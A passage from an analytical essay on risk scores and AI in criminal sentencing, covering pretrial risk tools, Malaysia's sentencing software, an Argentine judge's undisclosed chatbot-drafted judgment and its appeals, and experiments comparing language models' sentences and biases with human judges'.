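The researchers can observe r and s, but nobody can observe k. Because the cases were divided at random, k should be about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, the judge told a defendant his score and it scared him into behaving.

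The judge's error rate did not change significantly when she had the PSA, whether misbehaviour meant missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. Following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more errors than leaving the decision to her when misbehaviour meant missing court or committing a violent crime. It would also have imposed cash bail on too many people who didn't need it. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

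This is stronger evidence than Virginia's about whether a score improves decisions, because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random. But it covers one kind of hearing and apparently one judge, who might be unusually good. The total error rate also treats an unnecessary demand for bail as being as bad as a release that ends in an assault, and many people would disagree. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties where judges make the first decision from paper files without a live hearing. A score might help more there, since the judge has less information.

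### Fewer people in prison at no cost in crime

The best reason to use risk scores is that prisons hold many people who would do no harm if released. If a score can identify them, the state can release them, spend less, and keep their families together without more burglaries or thefts. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that decided pretrial detention cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. An equally accurate algorithm could instead reduce the jail population without increasing crime, so opponents of risk scores have to explain why the people it would release should stay locked up.

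The results from Virginia support part of this argument. The score sorted people by risk, and a recommendation kept some of them out of custody. The rest holds only if judges use the advice solely for leniency, and they didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

A legislature could require judges to comply. In one simulation in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, judges give every low-risk defendant a sentence without custody, and the chance of jail or prison for eligible defendants falls by about 19 percentage points. If low-risk people facing prison get twelve months in jail instead, the chance falls by about 7 points. Those are large reductions, but young defendants' sentences also become longer relative to those of older defendants, and the researchers declined to guess how much crime the released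 people would commit.

A milder rule might get some of the benefit. Virginia could require judges to give written reasons when they refuse a low-risk recommendation, and tell them that the lack of a recommendation is no reason for a harsher sentence. Requiring reasons might also reduce the racial gap that Ho found, since judges would have to explain why they refused probation to a Black defendant with a low score. A 19-year-old above the cut-off would still miss the recommendation because of his age, but the judge could divert him, as now, without giving reasons. Nobody has tested whether judges would follow such a rule, and evidence from defendants near Virginia's cut-off suggests that some of the extra people released would commit crimes that prison would have prevented.

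## Software that shaped sentences in Malaysia and Argentina

In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using software that recommended sentences. It proposed a prison term in months, whereas Virginia's judges saw only a ticked or empty box. The judiciary had helped to develop the software and used it in open court. Five years later, a judge in southern Argentina used a chatbot on part of a criminal judgment without telling anyone. The appeal court found out because he had left a line of the chatbot's output in the text.

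### A prison term on a courtroom screen

The Malaysian judiciary built the recommender with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*. SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, reported that the recommender drew on cases from 2014 to 2019 and covered only drug possession and rape. David Wong, then the chief judge of the two states, wanted to reduce disparity, meaning different penalties for offenders whose cases are legally the same. He said people everywhere complained about one offender getting a year in prison while another got only a fine. He also expected magistrates to save a little time because they would not have to look up earlier cases while listening to the lawyers.

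Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the system on 19 February 2020 in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah. According to SAYS's *A Malaysian court just sentenced 2 drug accused using artificial intelligence*, she typed in each defendant's occupation, marital status, age and previous convictions, and the weight of the drug. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that the recommendation appeared on the court's computers and on a huge screen, where the lawyers could see it too. She sentenced two men that day for possessing methamphetamine:

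| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 26 | 43 |
| Weight of the drug | 0.16 g | 0.01 g |
| Recommended term | 9 months | 10 months |
| Term imposed | 9 months | 12 months |

The older man had a sixteenth as much of the drug but got the longer recommendation. His record may explain this, since Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history* reports that he was already serving eight months for another drug offence. (The magistrate let the two terms run at the same time.) But the ten-month total does not show how much came from his record and how much from his age, job or marital status. This is a central objection to such systems in *Beyond black boxes and biases*, a study of AI and inconsistent sentencing, which argues that they weigh everything at once in a way that is hard to assess or challenge.

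The magistrate added two months to the software's recommendation of ten, so she wasn't simply copying it, but it may still have influenced her. If she would have given the man six months without it, seeing the figure of ten may have led her to a longer sentence. Nobody can check whether it did, as with Eric Loomis's sentence.

### What the software left out

Sarawak Information Systems said it had removed race from the variables to avoid biased recommendations. In a 2020 report, the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, called such measures valuable but said they did not make the system perfect, according to MalaysiaNow (2022). It also considered five years of cases limited compared with the databases used elsewhere.

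Software can reproduce racial bias from past sentences even when race is deleted from the data. Suppose earlier magistrates had been harsher on one ethnic group, and many people in that group worked as labourers. Software trained on those magistrates' sentences could recommend longer terms for labourers, which would carry over part of the bias. Virginia's risk score did not use race either, but it still labelled white defendants low-risk more often.

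The five facts that the magistrate reportedly typed in also leave out most of what a defence lawyer would raise, such as remorse, addiction or a sick child at home. Hamid Ismail, who defended the 43-year-old, said in SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) that AI cannot consider mitigating factors or use discretion as judges do.

The magistrate can adjust the recommendation for those factors herself, but she has to know what it already includes. If most of the earlier offenders pleaded guilty and said they were sorry, the typical sentence of ten months already includes some credit for remorse. She may count remorse twice if she takes off another month for it, or treat an unusually remorseful man like everyone else if she takes off nothing.

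The Khazanah Research Institute found that magistrates followed the recommendations in only a third of the cases it analysed. This is reassuring for anyone who worries about automation bias, but less so for Wong's aim of consistent sentences, because a recommender can achieve that only if magistrates mostly follow it or depart from it for good reasons. We can't tell from this figure what their reasons were. To find out whether disparity fell, researchers would have to compare sentences for similar offences before and after 2020. Stevenson and Doleac made this kind of comparison in Virginia.

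### The defence's objection

New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) reported that Ismail objected at the hearing. In BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022), he said he considered the use of AI in court unconstitutional because Malaysia's criminal procedure code does not provide for it. He also thought the recommended sentence was too harsh for a minor drug charge.

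The magistrate sentenced the lawyer's client despite the objection. No higher court appears to have ruled on it, and a magistrate's decision does not settle a constitutional question for other courts.

The missing provision in the code is not a very strong argument by itself, because a code need not list every book or database that a judge may consult. Ismail had a better argument available, which is that a defendant should be able to answer whatever counts against him. His client could see the ten months but could not show that the software had given some fact too much weight. Loomis made the same complaint about COMPAS, but it is stronger in Malaysia because the software there proposed the punishment itself rather than only estimating risk.

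Other Malaysian courts later tested the tools. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that federal authorities aimed to finish a nationwide trial that April, but that it was not entirely clear how courts would use the tools afterwards. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (June 2025) described Malaysia as in the middle of a national criminal justice review. Public sources don't establish whether magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak still consult the recommender in 2026.

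### One line above part IV

Esquel is a town in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia. In November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat there, climbed in and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. On 4 June 2025, Judge Carlos Richeri convicted a man of the crime, which Argentine law classes as robbery, and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison.

The appeal ruling, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), describes the evidence. A police officer who studied footage from nearby security cameras said he recognised the man and a grey Renault Clio like the one the man drove. An expert compared the footage with photographs of the man, his clothes and the car. The images were too poor for a full technical comparison, but the expert found a close resemblance. Three defence witnesses said the man had been working near another town.

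The defence lawyer asked Richeri to exclude both the footage and the expert's report, saying he had been unable to check how the police had extracted the videos. He also complained that the expert had dated his report 8 January, although the prosecution had told the defence that the examination would take place on 3 January. Richeri announced the conviction aloud at the end of the trial, with a brief explanation, and later gave his full reasons in writing. He rejected both objections in part IV of the written judgment. The line just above that part read, in English translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

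That line shows that a chatbot produced at least some of the wording of part IV, but not how much of the thinking it did. "Re-edited" suggests that Richeri gave it an existing draft. But Richeri didn't mention the chatbot in his judgment, so the appeal judges did not know which one he had used, what he had asked it or who had written the first version. One of them, Martín Zacchino, briefly considered whether a subordinate could have written the text. He rejected this partly because Richeri had no such staff and partly because the line was in the "neutral" Spanish typical of chatbots.

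The ruling contains no sign that the chatbot chose the prison term. Still, the footage and the expert's report were the prosecution's most important evidence, and the conviction might not have survived without them.

Part IV also described the footage as having been played at the trial, but the prosecutors had never played it. Zacchino noticed the error, though nobody could tell whether Richeri or the chatbot had made it. The last paragraph was strange too, because Richeri wrote as if he had weighed the two pieces of evidence before deciding whether he could use them.

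### Why the appeal court started again

The defence had not mentioned AI in its appeal. The three appeal judges raised the matter themselves, and on 15 October 2025 they annulled both the judgment and the trial.

The appeal judges began with the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), rules issued that April by the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut. Judges may use generative AI to help with drafting, but they must check everything it produces, protect personal data and never delegate a decision to it. The appeal judges thought Richeri had not checked the text properly, since he had signed it with the chatbot's line still in it. He also seemed to have given the chatbot the names of people in the case.

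Judge Carina Estefanía thought Richeri had done more than use a permitted tool carelessly. Careless use might have earned him a reprimand and left the conviction standing. Chubut's constitution requires judges to give logical and legal reasons, and its code of criminal procedure forbids them to delegate judicial functions to subordinates. She also relied on the right to a "natural judge", meaning the court that the law had assigned to such cases before the crime took place, and a chatbot has no jurisdiction. Because Richeri had not disclosed what he had asked the chatbot to do, neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning, and she thought he had probably delegated the decision.

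The appeal judges could have repaired part IV by considering the two objections themselves. They did not, Zacchino explained, because Argentine defendants have a right to have a second court review their conviction. If Richeri had never really answered the objections, the appeal court would be answering them for the first time, and the defendant would lose that review.

Estefanía therefore proposed a new trial under a different judge, and said the prosecutors could not use the retrial to show the videos they had failed to show before. Zacchino added that the new sentence could not be heavier than the old one.

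### The duty to give reasons

Judges give reasons so that the losing side knows what to challenge and a higher court can check the decision. A clear text from a chatbot might serve both purposes if the judge had checked it and agreed with it. But Zacchino quoted the Argentine jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón on another purpose. A judge who knows she will have to explain herself has to reason more carefully and critically from the start.

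Suppose the judge in the burglary case doesn't believe the 19-year-old's story about the threat to his brother, mainly because he wouldn't look at her while he told it. She decides to send him to prison for two years and asks a chatbot to write the reasons. It writes three good paragraphs about how carefully the burglars planned the break-in. The young man's lawyer can appeal by showing that the older man did all the planning, but can't challenge the judge's real reason because the judgment doesn't mention it. The appeal court will then examine an argument that played no part in her decision. If she had had to write the reasons herself, she might have noticed that frightened teenagers often avoid eye contact.

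Judges can hide their real reasons without a chatbot, and clerks sometimes draft judgments for them. A judge can make a draft her own, whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it, by checking each step against the evidence and changing whatever she disagrees with. But she can't meet the duty by signing reasons she hasn't thought through, however good they are. Even if the result is correct, she hasn't given the defendant's case the consideration he was entitled to.

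The leftover line is evidence, though not proof, that Richeri didn't do this checking. Careful readers can still miss a stray line, particularly in a text they mostly wrote themselves.

### The reversal

Five months after the annulment, on 13 March 2026, the province's highest court restored the conviction on the prosecutors' appeal (Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). It held that a court may annul a judgment only if the defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes the parties concrete harm. According to the court, appeal courts should review a judge's stated reasons, not how he arrived at them. His deliberation is secret, so he does not have to list the books, conversations or software that helped him. Breaking the AI directives is a breach of duty, but it does not automatically make a judgment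 void.

Both courts said that a judge may not delegate a decision to AI, and the Superior Tribunal added that judges are responsible for everything they sign. The courts disagreed about what to do when nobody knows whether a judge delegated the decision. The appeal judges in Esquel thought this uncertainty made the judgment void, while the Superior Tribunal thought the judgment stood until someone showed real harm.

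The Superior Tribunal's view has much in its favour. A new trial burdens victims and witnesses, and it would be absurd to hold one because a judge had let software correct his grammar. The defence can also still attack the stated reasons. If part IV is wrong about whether the prosecutors played the footage, the trial record will show it. Appeal courts do annul decisions over visible mistakes like this. According to Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia*, one in Azul, in the province of Buenos Aires, annulled a family court's decision in 2026 because it relied on false citations.

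But the Superior Tribunal also said that human control must be "real, critical" and must come before the judge issues the decision, and its ruling makes that very hard to enforce on appeal. To prove that a judge delegated his reasoning, a defendant would need the judge's conversation with the chatbot, and the judge doesn't have to reveal that there was one. Estefanía admitted that she and her colleagues would never have known about the chatbot without the leftover line. In future, a judge could avoid detection just by proofreading. *Listo para copiar y pegar*, a commentary in the newspaper Río Negro, asks what should happen if AI influences a judge's reasoning or brings errors and bias into it, and the ruling doesn't adequately address cases where the influence is invisible. The province of Buenos Aires has drafted a rule that would help. It would require courts to record in the case file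 when and how they used AI, according to La Nueva's *La Corte consulta a jueces para saber cómo abordar el desafío*.

The Superior Tribunal sent the defendant's appeal back to Esquel, where new judges must decide his original objections and follow the Tribunal's ruling on AI. In late September 2026, Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* said the file had returned to the appeal court and mentioned no new decision. More than a year after his conviction, his objections had apparently still not been decided.

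Richeri kept his post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* records that the Superior Tribunal opened an ethics investigation. Three lawyers also filed a complaint accusing him of poor performance with the Council of the Magistracy, which handles complaints against the province's judges. The Council shelved the complaint in November 2026 without a removal trial or any sanction, according to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026).

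### A Colombian judge who printed his questions

Estefanía wrote that she had found no earlier case of a judge using an AI assistant to develop his reasons, though she allowed that there might be one. Judge Juan Manuel Padilla had done so in Colombia on 30 January 2023, when he ruled on a request by a mother who could not afford the charges for her autistic son's medical appointments, therapy and transport. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* reports that Padilla discussed his use of ChatGPT on the radio and said that judges should be able to lean on such tools without being replaced by them.

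He had also openly included both his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment's reasons. The questions were about the right to health of autistic children, as a bulletin from the Corte Constitucional (2024), Colombia's constitutional court, explains. According to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the country's courts, he said he wanted to "extend the arguments" of the decision he had adopted.

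The constitutional court reviewed the case to find out whether a judge or a machine had decided it. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), issued on 2 August, did not treat the use of ChatGPT as a reason to overturn the decision. It ordered the health insurer not to charge the boy's family for his care and to cover transport for him and a companion. It also set out guidelines on AI for the country's judges and court staff. The following month, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura circulated the ruling to all of them in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

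Padilla's openness made the constitutional court's review much easier, because the court could read what he had asked and what ChatGPT had answered instead of guessing from a stray line. But arguments added after a judge has decided cannot be the reasons for the decision. His ruling has to be justified by the reasons he already had, with ChatGPT's answers as a supplement.

The case was also about a child's medical care, and nobody faced punishment. The ruling is only limited support for letting judges use ChatGPT's arguments in sentencing, because a mistake in a criminal case can put someone in prison, while a mistake in the boy's favour would have cost an insurer some money.

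### What each side could contest

The software that Malaysian magistrates used openly came closer to deciding a punishment than the chatbot that Richeri used without disclosing it. The software recommended the length of the sentence in months, whereas Richeri apparently used the chatbot only for two objections to the evidence. If the two AI companies' policies had applied, only OpenAI's could have allowed the Malaysian recommendation, and neither would have allowed a chatbot to settle the defence's objections without review.

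It is hard to be sure who formed the judgment in any of these cases. When the Malaysian magistrate imposed the recommended nine months, she may have agreed with the software or deferred to it, and the sentence would be the same either way. Her twelve-month sentence is easier to interpret, since at least the decision to go beyond ten months was hers. Richeri announced his verdict before he gave his written reasons, which suggests that the decision to convict was his own. It is much less clear that he decided for himself why the defence's objections should fail.

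The timing of disclosure also mattered. Ismail saw the recommended ten months while he could still argue against them, but he could not see how the software had reached that figure. The parties in Colombia could read ChatGPT's answers in full and check them against the law, but only after Padilla had ruled. The man in Esquel had Richeri's written reasons but learned about the chatbot only through his appeal, four months after his conviction. A court that wants to use such software in sentencing could show the defence the output before the hearing ends, then print it in the judgment with the judge's reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

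## Experiments that give judges' cases to language models

Researchers can compare how different judges would sentence the same defendant by giving them all one case file, which courts cannot do with real defendants. Since 2025, several teams have also given such files to language models. In most of these experiments, the models followed written rules more closely than people did, and their answers varied less. Whether that would make them better at punishing people depends on what the rules leave out and whether the models' consistent answers are good ones.

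### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the OpenAI model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The facts came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experimenters varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the decision under appeal agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point of law.

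Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the portrait of the defendant did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like the judges by rewriting the prompt, but failed. They describe GPT-4o as a "formalist judge", one who applies the rules as written.

The significance of this result depends on why the judges cared so little about precedent. They may have let their feelings about one man settle a question of law, which precedent is meant to prevent. Or they may have learned from experience, which the students didn't yet have, to notice when a rule works badly. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that the model's strictness might be a weakness. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI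 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He and Saran write that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on very old disagreements about what judging is.

At sentencing, much of what makes people feel sorry for the 19-year-old burglar, such as the threat to his brother, also reduces his culpability, so the court has to count it. Whether a man is likeable has no bearing on what a precedent requires, so an appeal on a point of law can't show whether GPT-4o would give mitigating facts their proper weight where the law makes them relevant.

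The finding about the judges is also fragile. Only about eight judges read each of the four versions of the case, so two or three unusual judges could have changed the result.

### A car accident with a textbook answer

A larger experiment found no sign that sympathy influenced judges. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska governed the claim. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while South Dakota has a looser standard that favors the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. The experimenters varied the court, the state where the accident happened, the state where both parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

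Although the judges had 50 minutes, which is long for an experiment, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. In a 2021 version of the paper, they noted that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

Posner and Saran later gave the problem to newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard. Some of the other models sometimes departed from the law, as the judges had. The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could have been due to chance.

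An answer counted as "correct" if it matched the law on an ordinary reading, a definition Posner and Saran took from the original experiment. They warn that a departure from the law isn't always lawless, because a standard gives the judge some discretion. A judge in South Dakota who thought the dispute had more to do with Kansas than with Nebraska may have been using that discretion. Memorization may also partly explain the models' perfect score, since Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public for years and could have been in the training data.

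This was a civil claim for money, so nobody faced punishment. The question also had an answer that a good law student could look up. Some parts of sentencing have answers like that, such as the maximum penalty for an offence or the starting point for a guideline category, and the experiment is some evidence that a recent model would get those right. A court choosing a term between two and six years for a burglary has no such answer to find, so nobody could mark a model's choice as correct.

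### Following the law or doing justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where following the rule and being fair lead to different outcomes. They ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases, and so did lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

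People balanced legal rules against justice, while the models mostly applied whichever one the prompt asked for and disregarded the other. In an invented example, a tenant might lose a right because she was in hospital and sent a notice one day late. Many people would hesitate over that. Based on Katz and Zamir's findings, a model would probably enforce the deadline if told to follow the law and disregard it if told to decide justly.

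A sentencing judge starts from a guideline, which exists so that similar burglars get similar terms, and then asks whether this burglar differs in some way that should count. A model that proposes sentences would need to do both. If a small change in the wording of a prompt can switch the model from one task to the other, whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of influence over the sentence.

Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The appeal judges in Esquel relied on the idea that a judge who has to explain her decision will think more carefully. Katz and Zamir's result gives that idea some support for humans but suggests that it does not apply to models. A model will write reasons for whatever it has decided, and Posner said in his lecture that such reasons may not be what produced the decision.

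Asking the models to consider sympathy for the people in the case made them somewhat less rigid, as did asking what a judge would decide instead of what the right decision was. They were still much more rigid than people.

A model's detachment also depends on the role it is given. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors with different political views in controversial American criminal cases, which produced 432,000 decisions. Defendants of different backgrounds made statements to the court, some emotional and some rebutting the case against them. A juror's assigned politics strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Emotional appeals could hurt the defendant, because the simulated jurors sometimes took them as a sign of guilt or found them inconsistent. Real juries can react the same way, so the simulation may be realistic, but a defendant's sentence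 should not rise because a program mistook his distress for guilt.

### Sentences from 123 retired judges

The most direct comparison on punishment is a University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026). It compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models. One kind of prompt asked only for a sentence, a second added a few worked examples, and a third told the model to reason step by step.

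The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Because nobody knows the right sentence, the researchers assessed accuracy by measuring how far each sentence fell from the judges' average, which they call a "conservative benchmark". All the models came closer to this average than the judges did. The researchers concluded that models, with the right prompts, can give more accurate sentences than human judges, and that a model that beats the judges on this measure is closer to any plausible right answer.

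A small example shows what is wrong with the last step. Five judges read the same case and propose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their proposals are on average 2.4 years away from it. A model that gives 10 years every time is only 2 years away, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. Yet if each defendant would otherwise have got one of the five judges at random, the model adds two years to the expected sentence, or 200 years of prison over a hundred such cases. Any model that gave a fixed sentence between 5.6 and 10.4 years would also count as more accurate than the judges.

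The model that says 10 isn't closer to every plausible right answer either:

| Right sentence | Judges' average distance from it | Model that always says 10 | Model that always says 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7.5 years | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 years | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 0 | 2 |

If the right sentence is below seven and a half years, a randomly chosen judge would on average have given the defendant a more accurate sentence.

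The last column shows what is right about the Haifa argument. A model that gives the judges' exact average is never further from the truth, whatever the truth is, than the judges are on average. In symbols, if the judges' sentences are x₁ to xₙ, their mean is x̄ and the right sentence is t, then

|x̄ − t| ≤ (|x₁ − t| + … + |xₙ − t|)/n

This holds because some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, and their errors partly cancel in the average. A court could get the same benefit by having five judges sentence every burglar and taking the mean, but no court can afford that. A model that stayed very close to the average would provide the benefit at low cost. It is therefore more useful to measure how far a model is from the average, and in which direction, than to test whether it is nearer than a typical judge. That test is too easy, and it gets easier the more the judges disagree.

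Even the exact average is a poor guide when judges disagree about what punishment is for. Suppose three judges would send an addicted burglar for treatment with no prison, and two would give him ten years. The average is four years, which none of the five thinks right. If no prison is the right sentence, the average is four years too long, while three of the five judges are right. The formula above still holds, but only just, because the judges' individual errors also average four years.

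An average also can't correct errors that all the judges share, and neither can a recommender trained on their past sentences. The benchmark therefore works best for showing a judge how her sentence compares with what others would have given on the same papers.

A related pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases and found that the models' predictions correlated strongly with the sentences courts had passed. The predictions were also close to the courts' sentences in overall severity. Correlation alone would not show this, because a model could rank offenders perfectly and still add two years to every sentence. The pilot is evidence against that kind of uniform error, at least for the courts and cases it covered.

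### What consistency is worth

In the example, an offender could get 4 years or 12 for the same crime, depending on the judge. A model that gave everyone the same sentence for the same crime would remove that difference, which is the main reason people want one. But the result is weaker evidence for using a model than it sounds.

The Haifa comparison is between 123 people and a few programs. One program's answers to a repeated question will vary less than the opinions of 123 people with different careers behind them. Developers can also reduce the variation by adjusting the randomness in a model's choice of words, and at the lowest setting a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time. Consistency produced by a setting is not evidence of good judgment, since a program that printed "eight years" for every crime would be even more consistent.

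Equal treatment also requires different sentences for people whose cases differ. Two fictional cases can't test this very well. A better test would be to change one legally relevant fact in a single burglary case, such as the threat to the younger man's brother, and see whether the sentence changes by a sensible amount. The next step would be to change a legally irrelevant fact and see whether the sentence stays the same.

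Models can also give inconsistent answers from one run to the next. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models for judgments on invented cases, aiming for ten valid answers to each version. In a job discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from \$20 million to \$325 million, although only the prestige of the employer changed. When asked to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, models gave answers from 3 to 9. Perhaps the Haifa models were more consistent partly because sentencing law narrows the choice, whereas Liu's prompts gave no indication of what a normal award would be.

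Two models can also each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. The models advised on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. With a basic prompt, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The Haifa pilot found much more agreement between models about sentences, so the problem may be smaller in sentencing. But if neighbouring courts bought different models, or one court replaced its model every year, a defendant's sentence could again depend on luck. This would be harder to notice, because everyone in the same court that year would get the same treatment.

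### Mothers, doctors and victims

Several teams have altered a fact that should make no difference and checked whether the sentence changed. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, wrote realistic Polish indictments for shoplifting, an offence that carried three months to five years in prison. The defendant hid an item in a jacket pocket and walked past the tills, and security guards caught the defendant about 50 metres from the door. The researchers varied the defendant's gender, the number of children from none to five, and the item's value from 1,000 to 10,000 zloty. They then had two models, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, pass sentence as if they were Polish judges.

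In the gender test, the researchers sent each model 600 prompts and got 565 usable sentences from one and 560 from the other. Across the study they found statistically significant disparities, particularly in how the models treated women with children. They had set the models' randomness to its lowest level, so these differences came from the text of the indictments. At a higher setting, the models often invented legal grounds or gave no clear sentence.

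Struniawski and colleagues count all three facts as legally irrelevant. That seems doubtful for the value of the stolen item, since a court that cares about proportionality will usually treat a theft of 10,000 zloty as more serious than one of 1,000. A defendant's children can also be relevant, because imprisoning a parent punishes them too. Gender is the clearest test of the three. Both models were already old when the study came out, so it shows that this kind of disparity can happen but is weak evidence of what a court would get from a model today.

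Liu tested newer models for two biases that psychologists have found in people. One is thinking better of someone's character merely because she is a victim. The other is the halo effect, where prestige influences unrelated judgments.

| What changed | Effect on people in earlier research | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad, or doesn't | Her moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
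| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious, or ordinary | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor, or a receptionist | About 8 months longer for the doctor | From 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
| The expert witness comes from Ohio State, or Yale | Death sentence rating up 1.5 points out of 10 | Up 0.1 to 0.6 points |

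The models mostly did better than people on prestige, though DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist. A longer sentence for the doctor isn't obviously a bias, since patients trust doctors more and a doctor who steals from them betrays that trust. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two tests.

The models rated the victim more highly than people did. This could matter if a higher opinion of the victim led to a harsher sentence for the offender, but Liu measured only the opinion. Liu also reports that the models did not think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to some intimacy, as people tend to do, but the evidence for this is weak. Only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both versions of the assault, and both gave the victim 9 out of 9 each time. Because these ratings are at the top of the scale, they can't show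 whether the models' opinion of the victim differed between versions. Small gaps elsewhere in the table could easily be noise, since there were only about ten answers for each version.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that they recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the story, and changing the prompt reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. This may be because developers overcorrected when training models against prejudice towards minorities. A longer sentence based on sexual orientation is equally unfair whether the defendant is straight or gay.

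### Race, dialect and the wording of the question

The best-known finding on race comes from a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models a statement by a hypothetical murder defendant and asked whether he should get life in prison or death. The models chose death more often when the statement was in African American English than when it was in standard American English, although the prompt never mentioned race. The models in that study are now several generations old.

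Newer models still react to the dialect, at least in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less employable, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. The pattern was much less uniform when a name, rather than the dialect, conveyed the writer's race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found a penalty for the dialect in housing decisions across ten models, but it was only modestly larger than the differences in how the models treated people described by trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. These studies show that the association Hofmann's team found has survived, but neither tested whether a current model would still act on it when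 choosing a sentence.

Recent models look much fairer when a prompt states race openly. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (November 2026) described pairs of people who differed in race, and sometimes in other characteristics too, and asked models for a verdict on each pair. Some questions were normative, about how people should be treated, and others were descriptive, about how they are treated. On the normative questions about criminal justice, the models almost always treated both people equally. But on the descriptive questions where only race differed, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B gave unequal verdicts in every scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Mistral Large 3 in 57%, Qwen3-32B in 23% and GPT-5.5 in none.

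An unequal answer to a descriptive question may be accurate, since courts do treat people unequally. But a judge might not notice which kind of question she has asked. "What sentence should this man get?" and "What sentence would this man get?" differ by one word, yet the second leads the model to include any discrimination it has learned to expect. Katz and Zamir found that models were slightly less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision. A court that used this method to get more humane recommendations could also bring in racial disparities.

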